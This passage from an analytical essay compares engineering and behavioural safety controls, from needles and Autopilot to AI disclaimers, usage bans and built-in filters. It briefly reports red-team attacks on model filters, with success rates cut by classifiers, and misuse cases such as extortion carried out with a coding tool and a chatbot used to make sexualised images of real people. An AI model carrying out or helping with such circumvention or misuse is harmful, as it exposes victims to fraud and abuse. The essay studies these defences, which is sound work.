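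The pledges therefore do not shift responsibility onto users, and if companies kept them fully, they would shift it toward the companies. The user agreements do shift it onto users, by giving them a duty to check and sometimes a cost to bear. The agreements have the greatest effect on everyday harms, which the pledges leave largely uncovered, so an AI company can make demanding promises about rare disasters while its contracts make customers responsible for everyday harms. The Great Western's safety campaign and Rule Book, by contrast, dealt with the same accidents and gave the same instructions.

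Companies can enforce user agreements more easily than users can enforce safety pledges. A company can close a user's account for breaking the agreement. Users are not parties to a company's voluntary pledge, so they usually have no direct way to hold the company to it if the company weakens it, although a lawyer might later use the pledge as evidence. When four leading developers retreated from their promises to pause, their customers' obligations did not change.

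## Behavioural and engineering controls in workplaces and on roads

A contract that requires customers to check every answer prevents harm only if they do so. For decades, researchers have compared measures that rely on people's behaviour with changes to equipment, in workplaces and on roads. Changes to equipment have usually prevented more injuries, but fewer good studies support this than one might expect.

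### What the workplace studies found

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) makes the broadest comparison. It was written for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of evidence on social policy, and covers 100 studies of 120 interventions. Sixteen of the studies assigned safety measures at random, 30 compared groups with and without a measure before and after its introduction, and 54 tracked injuries or other outcomes over time. The reviewers rated 50 of the 120 evaluations as low quality.

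Most effects are reported as odds ratios. The odds of injury are the number of people who get hurt divided by the number who don't. The odds ratio is the odds in the group with the safety measure divided by the odds in the group without it, so 1 means no difference and a ratio below 1 means lower odds of injury with the measure.

| Type of measure | Odds ratio in the first year | 95% confidence interval |
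|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | 0.28 | 0.10–0.75 |
| Programmes combining individual and organisational measures | 0.62 | 0.40–0.96 |
| Counselling and group discussion | 0.67 | 0.38–1.21 |
| Inspection and enforcement | 0.86 | 0.77–0.95 |
| Teaching | 0.90 | 0.56–1.46 |
| Physical training | 1.04 | 0.75–1.44 |

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 workers would normally get hurt in a year. Engineering controls, with an odds ratio of 0.28, would reduce that to about 30, and teaching, with an odds ratio of 0.90, to about 91. The confidence intervals are wide, ranging from 11 to 77 injured workers with engineering controls and from 59 to 140 with teaching, so teaching may have had no effect.

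Dyreborg and colleagues found strong evidence that measures aimed at a group or organisation prevent more injuries than attempts to change individuals. They argue that training should not be expected to reduce injuries without other measures, though they do not conclude that employers should stop training people. Programmes that worked at both levels did better, but every controlled study of such a programme included at least one engineering control, which may explain much of the benefit. The one randomised trial among these studies found a smaller effect, 0.88, which could be due to chance.

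Enforcement had small effects, and it had none in the only randomised trial, which was in Ontario. The odds ratio for follow-up beyond three years is 0.77 in the review's text but 0.96 in its summary table, though both favour enforcement. Inspections that led to penalties were more effective than advisory visits. Even a small reduction can prevent many injuries when inspectors cover thousands of firms.

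The effect of a law depended on what it required. Needlestick injuries fell (odds ratio 0.68) after American legislation made safer needles compulsory. Rules requiring training for surface miners and education for teenage tractor drivers had no convincing effect.

### How solid the engineering figure is

The figure of 0.28 appears to combine only two studies. In one, hospitals introduced safer bins for used needles and other sharp instruments. The odds ratio was 0.18 for injuries involving the bins, but 0.85 for all injuries from sharp instruments, including those that happen before disposal, which a safer bin cannot prevent.

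The other study took place in nine American supermarkets, where workers cut themselves opening boxes. Some shops gave staff a 15-minute lesson with their old knives, some gave the lesson along with a safer knife, and others changed nothing. This made it possible to compare training with equipment, whereas Aldrich's figures for American industry could not separate the effects of posters and machine guards because firms had introduced them together. Compared with the shops that changed nothing, the odds ratio for cuts was 0.91 for the lesson alone and 0.51 for the lesson with a safer knife, but the confidence intervals are so wide that chance could explain either result.

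The gap between engineering and teaching is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because researchers often judge the two by different sets of injuries. They usually judge a safer needle by needlestick injuries, the only kind it could prevent, but often judge a safety course by all injuries at work, including many that the course never mentioned. Dyreborg and colleagues note that 44 per cent of their studies counted every type of injury, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

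Other studies still support engineering controls. West Virginia logging companies that replaced chainsaws with tree-cutting machines had far fewer injuries than companies that did not, with an odds ratio of 0.27 over more than three years. The odds ratio for a redesigned production line at a paper mill was 0.44. However, the reviewers found only limited evidence that engineering controls have a small long-term benefit.

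### Taking the old needle away

Hospitals provide the clearest evidence that engineering controls work better when they remove the less safe option. In two studies, hospitals trained staff to use safer needles and then removed the old ones. Needlestick injuries fell by 80 per cent in one and 51 per cent in the other. A Texas hospital introduced safer needles but left the old ones available, and injuries fell by only 22 per cent.

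Equipment for lifting patients presents the same difficulty, because it can protect nurses' backs only if they fetch it. When one medical centre introduced mobile lifts, injuries did not change. At a community hospital in the same study, injuries fell by 44 per cent, but staff seldom used the lifts. The hospital had also begun charging each clinical unit for its injuries, which gave units a reason to report fewer.

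Dyreborg and colleagues call an engineering control *passive* if it works without anybody deciding to use it, and *active* if somebody must decide to use it. In controlled studies, passive controls had a pooled odds ratio of 0.31. In the studies that tracked injuries over time, however, passive and active controls had almost the same ratio (0.58 and 0.55). The hospital cases are a good argument for passive controls, but the pooled figures do not establish that passive controls work better than active ones.

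### Training changes behaviour more than injuries

Workers may act on what they learn despite the weak results for teaching. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) found 22 randomised trials and examined the effects on behaviour and health separately. It measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally vary.

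The median effect on behaviour was 1.09. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained worker behaved more safely than about 86 per cent of untrained workers. The median effect on health was −0.04, or practically nothing.

These results come from the only studies that were good enough, six of behaviour and five of health. Several concerned office ergonomics, so the health outcomes were often aches rather than accidents. Most courses in the full set of trials lasted a single session, and many studies followed workers for only a few months. A longer course might prevent injuries, but these trials could not have detected that. Robson and colleagues recommend that employers continue training workers but warn against expecting large effects on health.

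*Interventions to reduce injuries in construction workers*, a Cochrane review of 17 studies, included no randomised trials, and the reviewers rated all the evidence as very low quality. Training did not significantly reduce injuries, and results for new regulations varied so much that the reviewers could not say whether regulation helped. A safety campaign within one company was followed by fewer injuries, but a regional campaign was not.

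One of the construction studies tested a subsidy for safer scaffolding. Before the subsidy, the firms that received it had 3.89 times the fall injury rate of the firms that did not. Afterwards the ratio was 0.93. This is a large drop, but the later ratio is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 2.91. Firms with unusually bad records also tend to improve somewhat without any intervention, because part of a bad record is bad luck.

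Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), written by RAND Europe researchers, updated this work by examining 53 reviews published since 2015. Twelve were about education and training, and only four were about technology and engineering. The report counts the Campbell review among 18 that met a high methodological standard, but finds the underlying studies too sparse and varied to support general conclusions about what works across industries.

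They also found that researchers rarely measure injuries. In one review of safety training, only three of 90 evaluations recorded accident or injury rates. Most recorded something easier to count, such as what workers knew. Robson and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust these substitute measures, since even a large change in behaviour did not reliably improve health.

### Driver lessons and vehicle standards

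Randomised trials of driver education are much larger than most workplace trials, and their results are less favourable to education. Cochrane's *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* covers 24 trials of courses for people who already had licences. In the 15 trials with usable crash data, drivers who took a course had 0.98 times the crash risk of those who did not (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.01). Because some analyses included nearly 300,000 people, the reviewers could rule out even a modest benefit.

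School driving lessons can lead teenagers to get their licences sooner, which gives them more time on the road in which to crash. Roberts (2001), in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes*, describes a New Zealand trial in which boys who took lessons got their licences after 111 days, compared with 300 days for other boys. For girls, the figures were 105 and 415 days. In an Australian trial, 42 per cent of pupils had at least one crash, whether or not they had received the lessons.

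Changes to cars appear to have saved many lives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American agency that William Haddon first headed, estimates in *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* that federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that the safety features cost about $1 trillion and produced benefits worth $17.3 trillion. It attributes 63 per cent of the net benefit to legal requirements and the rest to features that manufacturers fitted voluntarily.

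These totals are not directly comparable with the results of driver education trials, which measure how a course changes people's risk. NHTSA uses a model to estimate the total number of lives saved over half a century. *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) points out that an earlier NHTSA report, covering 1960 to 2012, did not estimate the effect of efforts to change drivers' behaviour.

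Seat belts also complicate the comparison because they are engineering devices that, unlike airbags or stronger door latches, work only if people fasten them. In the same report, NHTSA (2015) credited belts with 329,715 of the 613,501 lives saved, or more than half. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection* (2021) reports that, among occupants of passenger vehicles who died in crashes in 2019 and whose belt use was known, 47 per cent were not wearing one. Much of the benefit credited to vehicle design therefore came from design and behaviour together.

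### A supervised car and a driverless one

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Tesla's instructions make the driver responsible for preventing a crash by requiring them to watch the road and be ready to take over. But the Air France pilots' experience suggests that a driver with little to do for long periods will find it hard to stay alert.

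NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The company disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to update the software. The update made warnings more prominent and added checks on whether drivers were paying attention. It also suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks. The warnings were behavioural controls, while the suspension was closer to an engineering control because the car enforced it.

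In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" had apparently played a part. It immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the new software had continued to crash, and the agency soon listed 20 such cases. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Nobody can tell from 20 crashes whether the update reduced the risk without knowing how far the updated cars had travelled. But the optional part of the remedy had the same weakness as safe needles stocked beside the old kind, because it depended on people choosing to use it.

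In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a crash from April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His Tesla ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, partly because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed.

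The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee, the driver, and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million of the $329 million total, although the jury had found the driver more at fault. The company said it would appeal.

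Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, and passengers have no duty to watch the road, so the company remains responsible for how the car drives, though another road user may still cause a crash. Waymo also cannot fix a fault by telling a driver to pay more attention. After its cars hit gates and chains, Waymo changed the driving software in a 2025 recall.

Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The comparison depends on an estimate of how often people would crash on the same kinds of road, which is difficult to make because people don't report every crash.

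The figure does not show that Waymo's responsibility for its cars makes them safer than Teslas. Waymo chooses the areas where it operates, maps them in detail, and uses radar and laser sensors as well as cameras. Tesla owners use Autopilot in many more places, often on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. A Tesla driver may also prevent a crash by taking over, or cause one by interfering, so Autopilot's record depends on both the driver and the software. A fair test would compare similar cars on similar roads, varying only the driver's duty to supervise.

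### Exceptions to the ranking

Some of the most successful measures in the Campbell review were near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. A Norwegian metalworking firm made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and stayed low for ten years. The study had no comparison group, but the fall was large and immediate. Goggles depend on each worker's cooperation, but this employer could see who was wearing them and dismiss those who repeatedly did not.

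Training also worked for drivers at a Swedish telephone company. They spent nearly eight hours practising manoeuvres, skids and driving while describing the road aloud. Over two years, they had fewer accidents than a comparison group, with an odds ratio of 0.60. A second group, which held discussions, did slightly better, at 0.53, perhaps partly because the company had promised to act on the drivers' suggestions. The ratio was 0.72 for a third group, which had money deducted from a shared bonus after each accident. That result is the least certain because colleagues who stood to lose the bonus may have discouraged drivers from reporting accidents.

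People can also defeat engineering controls. Some Tesla drivers attached a weight to the steering wheel so that the sensor would register a hand. In 2018 NHTSA ordered the seller of one such device, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it. Like the factory workers who got around machine guards, these drivers found the safeguard a nuisance and were not trying to cause crashes.

A more general objection is *risk compensation*, the idea that people take more risks when they feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that riskier driving had offset the benefits of safer cars and moved some of the danger to pedestrians. An experiment with Munich taxis supported the idea for anti-lock brakes. Drivers whose taxis had them drove more aggressively than the other drivers and had about as many accidents.

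But compensation does not always cancel the benefit. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater belt use reduced deaths and found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. One possible reason for the difference is that drivers notice better brakes whenever they stop hard, whereas a belt doesn't change how the car handles. If so, compensation should be greatest when people can feel that a safeguard gives them more room for error.

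Engineering controls may also need training to work, even though the hierarchy puts engineering first. The hospitals that removed their old needles had first taught staff to use the new ones, so their results reflect the combined effect of training and engineering.

Finally, expensive redesigns are hard to test. Only three of the 17 studies of engineering controls in the Campbell review were randomised, all of small items: surgical gloves, catheters and injection needles. A company will rarely let researchers choose at random which factory gets a new production line, and is more likely to start where accidents are worst. At the paper mill, the department with the redesigned line had about six times the accident rate of the comparison department, so some of its improvement may have been a return to normal. Dyreborg and colleagues therefore argue for using observational studies more, especially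 for long-term effects.

### What should carry over to AI

The hospital findings give AI developers a reason to prefer safeguards that don't depend on the user's decisions. Developers choose whether a safeguard is on by default and whether customers can turn it off. If a safer setting is optional, some of the people who most need it will probably never select it, just as some staff kept using the old needles.

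Autopilot is an even closer comparison because it requires people to supervise software that usually performs well. A programmer who has accepted a hundred good changes from an agent may not notice that the next one is dangerous. A contract can make the programmer responsible for checking, but the evidence from driving gives little reason to think this will keep anyone alert.

Training is more promising when an employer is involved. A hospital that uses a medical chatbot has some of the Norwegian employer's ability to supervise. It can teach doctors about the chatbot's common errors, check whether they verify doses, and act when they do not. A developer with hundreds of millions of users cannot supervise them this way, and most of them will never take a course. If it tests a warning, it should count the harmful mistakes users make afterwards, as well as asking whether they remember the warning.

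The workplace effects should not be expected to be the same size for chatbots. A needle has one sharp end, which stays in the same place and can be covered. A chatbot can give dangerous answers to many different questions, and a new version may fail on questions that the old one handled well. A needle's sheath also leaves nurses free to give injections, whereas a chatbot's filter can block useful requests along with harmful ones.

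How well a control works also depends on what the user intends. Workers who bypass a guard usually want to finish a job faster, so a more convenient guard may solve the problem. None of the trials of knives, needles or lifting equipment tested a control against someone who wanted the harmful result, as a fraudster does.

Removing a feature is the closest AI equivalent to removing the old needles. For example, Claude cannot generate images of people, though a user may still find another company's model that can.

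## Whether disclaimers and usage rules change how people use AI

A warning prevents a mistake only if the person notices it, understands it, believes that it applies, and can act on it. AI companies put warnings in the agreement users accept at sign-up and in notices beside or inside the chatbot's answers. Hardly anyone reads the agreement. People do see the notices, but in most experiments they still follow the chatbot's advice.

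### Few people open the terms

Customers usually accept online terms by clicking a button next to a link. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join an invented social network called NameDrop. Almost three-quarters agreed to its privacy policy without opening it. The terms of service appeared on everyone's screen and should have taken about 16 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Ninety-three per cent agreed to the terms, and 98 per cent missed clauses that let NameDrop share their data with the National Security Agency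 and take their first-born child as payment.

Older people did little better. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, and 83 per cent accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another spare organ. Some may have seen the clause and assumed no court would enforce it. People also have less reason to read carefully when they are reviewing a website for a survey. But the software shoppers were real customers, and they rarely opened the agreement.

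The way a policy is displayed makes some difference to whether people read it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80 per cent of participants agreed to a linked policy without opening it. Participants who were shown the full 451-word policy on the screen spent nearly a minute on it. An AI company that wanted customers to know one important rule could therefore put it on the sign-up page. An agreement can't make users more careful if they don't read it, though it may still affect who pays for a harm.

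### Disclaimers inside the answers

Being short and always visible makes the disclaimer under a chat window easier to notice, but people may come to ignore it, since they tend to stop noticing messages that never change. A model can instead put a warning in its answer, where the user is already looking, though newer models rarely include one common kind of warning.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, sent 500 medical questions to 17 models, three times each. They looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one.

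| Year of the models | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all years, disclaimers were least common in answers about medication safety and drug interactions, appearing in 2.5 per cent of them. For medical images, the paper reports a fall from 19.6 to 1.05 per cent, but the second figure looks too low. The paper's own results for the four 2025 models average about 10 per cent, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added many disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a newer and much smaller test, found disclaimers in 14 of 50 answers about images of back problems.

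Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which remains very common. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97 per cent indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional, and the advice was firmer in urgent cases. The choice of questions explains part of the difference. All came from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen a professional in person, so a referral was usually sensible.

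The decline in disclaimers is less worrying than it appears, because a patient with chest pain gains little from reading that a chatbot is not a doctor and much more from advice to go to hospital immediately.

### Lower trust, same influence

People can notice and understand a warning without letting it change their decision. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that had been instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's added that this can damage relationships and well-being.

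The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective, so at least some people noticed and understood them. But participants remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment cannot rule out a small benefit of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that flattery sways others while doubting that it sways them. The warnings also did not change how understood and cared for people felt, and flattery may work through those feelings.

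A study of political persuasion had a similar result. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave about 500 Americans a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. About 100 of them then read the notice that ChatGPT displays: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice had no significant effect on their trust in AI or on how far they accepted the article's claims. Another group, who first read a longer explanation of why AI can be wrong, trusted AI less, but the article influenced them about as much.

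Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the same notice on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases and then read an argument for the other diagnosis, which the researchers presented as ChatGPT's. They changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the notice and 15.3 per cent without it. The title overstates this evidence. Each case fitted both diagnoses, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. The students also resisted the advice so often that a warning could not have made much difference, and the odds ratio of 1.09 has a wide confidence interval (0.46 to 2.59).

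One experiment did find a benefit. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 Americans two difficult logic questions from the law-school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose advice that was right about half the time on the logic questions. One group's advice always ended with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might not know the user's full situation. A second group saw words highlighted in red where the model was uncertain, and a third saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

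The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| Form of the advice | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 66% | 44% |
| Fixed disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer implied, not stated | 58% | 63% |

Without a disclaimer, people followed correct advice only 1.17 times as often as wrong advice. With one, they followed it 1.62 times as often, a significant improvement (p = 0.04). Highlighting and implied answers helped people reject wrong advice but also seemed to make them reject more correct advice. None of the three methods significantly improved the ratio in the other task, which involved jars. The disclaimer's benefit could easily be due to chance, since it appeared in only one task and depends on just two questions.

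The highlighting may have failed partly because people misunderstood it. It marked words the model had considered improbable, which are not always in the claims most likely to be false, and the researchers did not explain this to participants.

Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate a disclaimer's influence from one to five. The average was 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with one.

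### Being able to check

Even someone who takes a warning seriously needs a way to find out which answers are wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with a chatbot. One version always argued for the right answer and another for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the version that was always right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the rates were 38 per cent for the version that was always right and 48 per cent for the one that was always wrong.

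Jones and colleagues did not test a disclaimer, and they chose questions that most people answer little better than by guessing. But many people consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code soon finds out whether it works, but a patient who asks about a dose may get no feedback until the medicine has done harm. A notice to "check important info" therefore makes the patient responsible for checking an answer they have no means to check.

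Wanting to get the right answer does not fully protect people from bad AI advice. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that usually gave wrong answers. Paying participants for accuracy raised their score from 9 to 16 per cent, still below the 27 per cent scored by people who worked without AI.

### Warnings about a particular claim

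A more specific warning can direct people to the part of an answer that needs checking. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In one study they cite, such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

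Citing sources also seems to help people judge when to rely on a chatbot. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult questions with a chatbot's help. When its answers came with sources, people accepted more of the correct ones and fewer of the wrong ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, unless the explanation was visibly inconsistent.

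The second experiment by Spearing and colleagues tested a correction of the article's specific claims. The correction reduced the article's influence, and combining it with the general explanation of AI's faults removed the influence entirely. But someone can only correct a claim they know is false, and a developer whose model answers millions of new questions usually doesn't know which answers are false.

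*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the phrasing. Such wording helps only if it appears mainly in answers that are likely to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented cases to test whether disclaimers were more common in more dangerous answers. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between disclaimers and danger, so patients could not have used the disclaimers to tell which advice to distrust.

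These warnings require more work from the developer than a fixed notice does, because the developer has to find where its model fails, connect answers to reliable sources, or train the model to estimate its own uncertainty. They are still behavioural controls because the user must respond to them, but the developer shares the work of finding the error.

### Answering first and learning to question

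Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the chatbot's, which might encourage them to compare the two instead of simply accepting the advice. The experiment by Bo and colleagues cannot show whether this works, because every participant answered first. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues also answered first, and when they received no feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong still persuaded them almost half the time. Answering first therefore does not reliably prevent people from accepting wrong advice, although they might have done even worse without it.

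The effect of training depends partly on what it involves. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text about how it works and fails. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's advice. Those who read the longer text accepted 49 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 56 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rejected 37 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 19 per cent in the other group. The longer text apparently made students more suspicious but no better at spotting errors.

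A longer, more practical course had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised judging a chatbot's answers and improving their questions. Two days later, all 116 used a chatbot to solve science problems. The researchers suggested questions to ask it, some of them too vague to get a good answer. When pupils used one of these, those who had attended the workshop followed up 59 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the other pupils. The workshop group also judged the answers more accurately and scored slightly higher.

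The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test. The study also doesn't show whether the habit lasts. Still, unlike a line under a chat window, the workshop gave pupils practice in what they would later need to do, as the Swedish telephone company's course did for its drivers.

### Rules, bans and threat reports

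A usage rule can also influence people because they fear losing their account. Developers look for violations with automated filters and with investigators who examine patterns across accounts, such as many similar requests or payment details that match a banned customer's. Developers can then warn the customer, restrict the account or close it.

Some companies publish threat reports about the misuse they find. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including networks engaged in scams, malicious hacking and covert influence campaigns. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had banned a criminal who used its programming tool in a data-theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. These reports can help other companies recognise the same methods.

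But these numbers cover only the misuse that a company detected. If a developer bans 10,000 accounts in the spring and 20,000 in the autumn, misuse may have doubled, detection may have improved, or the company may have started banning people for lesser offences. Some of the autumn accounts may belong to people it had already banned in the spring, and others to innocent customers. The extortionist was also banned only after targeting the 17 organisations, so the ban could protect only later victims.

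To estimate how much harm its bans prevented, a company would need to know what the banned people did next, including with new accounts and other firms' models, and estimate what they would have done without the ban. It could learn something about deterrence by randomly choosing which customers with minor violations to warn, then comparing the later conduct of those who were warned and those who weren't.

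The count of networks and the extortion case do not measure deterrence. Workplace enforcement has small and mixed effects, and it is only a rough guide here because an employer can watch its workers, while a banned chatbot user may be able to return under another name. Bans should therefore do more to deter a business that depends on its account than a fraudster who has several disposable ones.

Fraudsters do not need to read a usage policy to know that fraud is forbidden. A rule does not deter careless users who have not read it until the company warns them or blocks a request. Closing an account can slow down even people it does not deter, because they have to find another way in. In that respect, a ban is more like an engineering control than a warning is.

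### Whom a warning helps

Defenders of warnings can accept most of these findings. A line of text takes almost no effort to add, lets adults decide for themselves, and, unlike a mistaken refusal, doesn't block legitimate work. With hundreds of millions of users, even an effect too small for these experiments to detect could prevent many mistakes.

The defence is partly right, but warnings also burden users. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's faults rejected more of its correct answers. Reading every agreement in full would also take far more time than most people are willing to spend. Economists have argued that a few careful readers can protect everyone else, because companies will drop unfair terms to keep those readers as customers. Bakos and colleagues tested that idea, and one or two readers in every thousand are probably too few to protect everyone else.

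Warnings plausibly help people who do not yet know that chatbots make things up and who have some way to check, as lawyers and programmers usually do. They may also help people who already tend to think questions through. Jones and colleagues found that those who most enjoy demanding thought were best at resisting the chatbot's persuasion.

A disclaimer helps a patient who cannot verify a dose much less than it helps someone who can check the AI's answer. It also does much less for someone who wants reassurance after a quarrel, because they would have to doubt an answer they hoped to hear. A teenager in crisis may be unable to act on a warning, and a fraudster has no reason to.

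## What safeguards built into AI systems prevent

A *built-in safeguard* is an engineering control inside an AI system. It can protect someone who has never read the usage policy, cannot check an answer or is unable to heed a warning. The best filters stop most attempts to get information about weapons and rarely interfere with everyday requests. But a safeguard helps only where a company has installed it. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced huge numbers of sexualised images of real people just by asking for them.

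### Where each safeguard acts

A developer has several chances to stop a chatbot from giving a harmful answer, such as instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The first comes before training. A language model learns from a huge collection of text, and if the developer removes dangerous material from that text, the model has little of it to give. A quick search finds documents that contain certain terms, and a classifier selects which of them to remove.

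Refusal training comes later, once the model can answer questions. The developer scores the model's answers to many requests and adjusts it to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model learns to decline the question about the virus but retains information about viruses. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also rewarded answers that are as helpful as safety allows, so a student might get the general biology without the laboratory steps.

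Filters work separately from the model. An input filter checks the request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off. A developer can change a filter without retraining the model, which is useful when someone finds a new way past the filter.

*Age prediction*, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in January 2026, works at the account level. It estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and the age they gave. It then limits sexual role play, violent content and depictions of self-harm for likely minors. Adults misjudged as minors can prove their age.

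Any system that tries to identify minors will miss some of them and wrongly restrict some adults. If 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults, it would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults and miss ten minors. A more cautious setting would catch some of those ten but restrict more adults.

Removing a feature comes closest to eliminating the hazard, because users cannot restore the feature by rewording their prompts. In November 2025 the companion app Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. It kept the feature for adults, so the protection depends on how well the company's age checks identify minors.

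### What filters catch and what they cost

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers listed permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They used a model to generate examples of each kind and trained input and output filters on them. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written attacks. The filters reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

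The filters raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which a light filter checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that needs more computing. This design refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic and used about a fortieth of the computing of a filter that examined every exchange in full.

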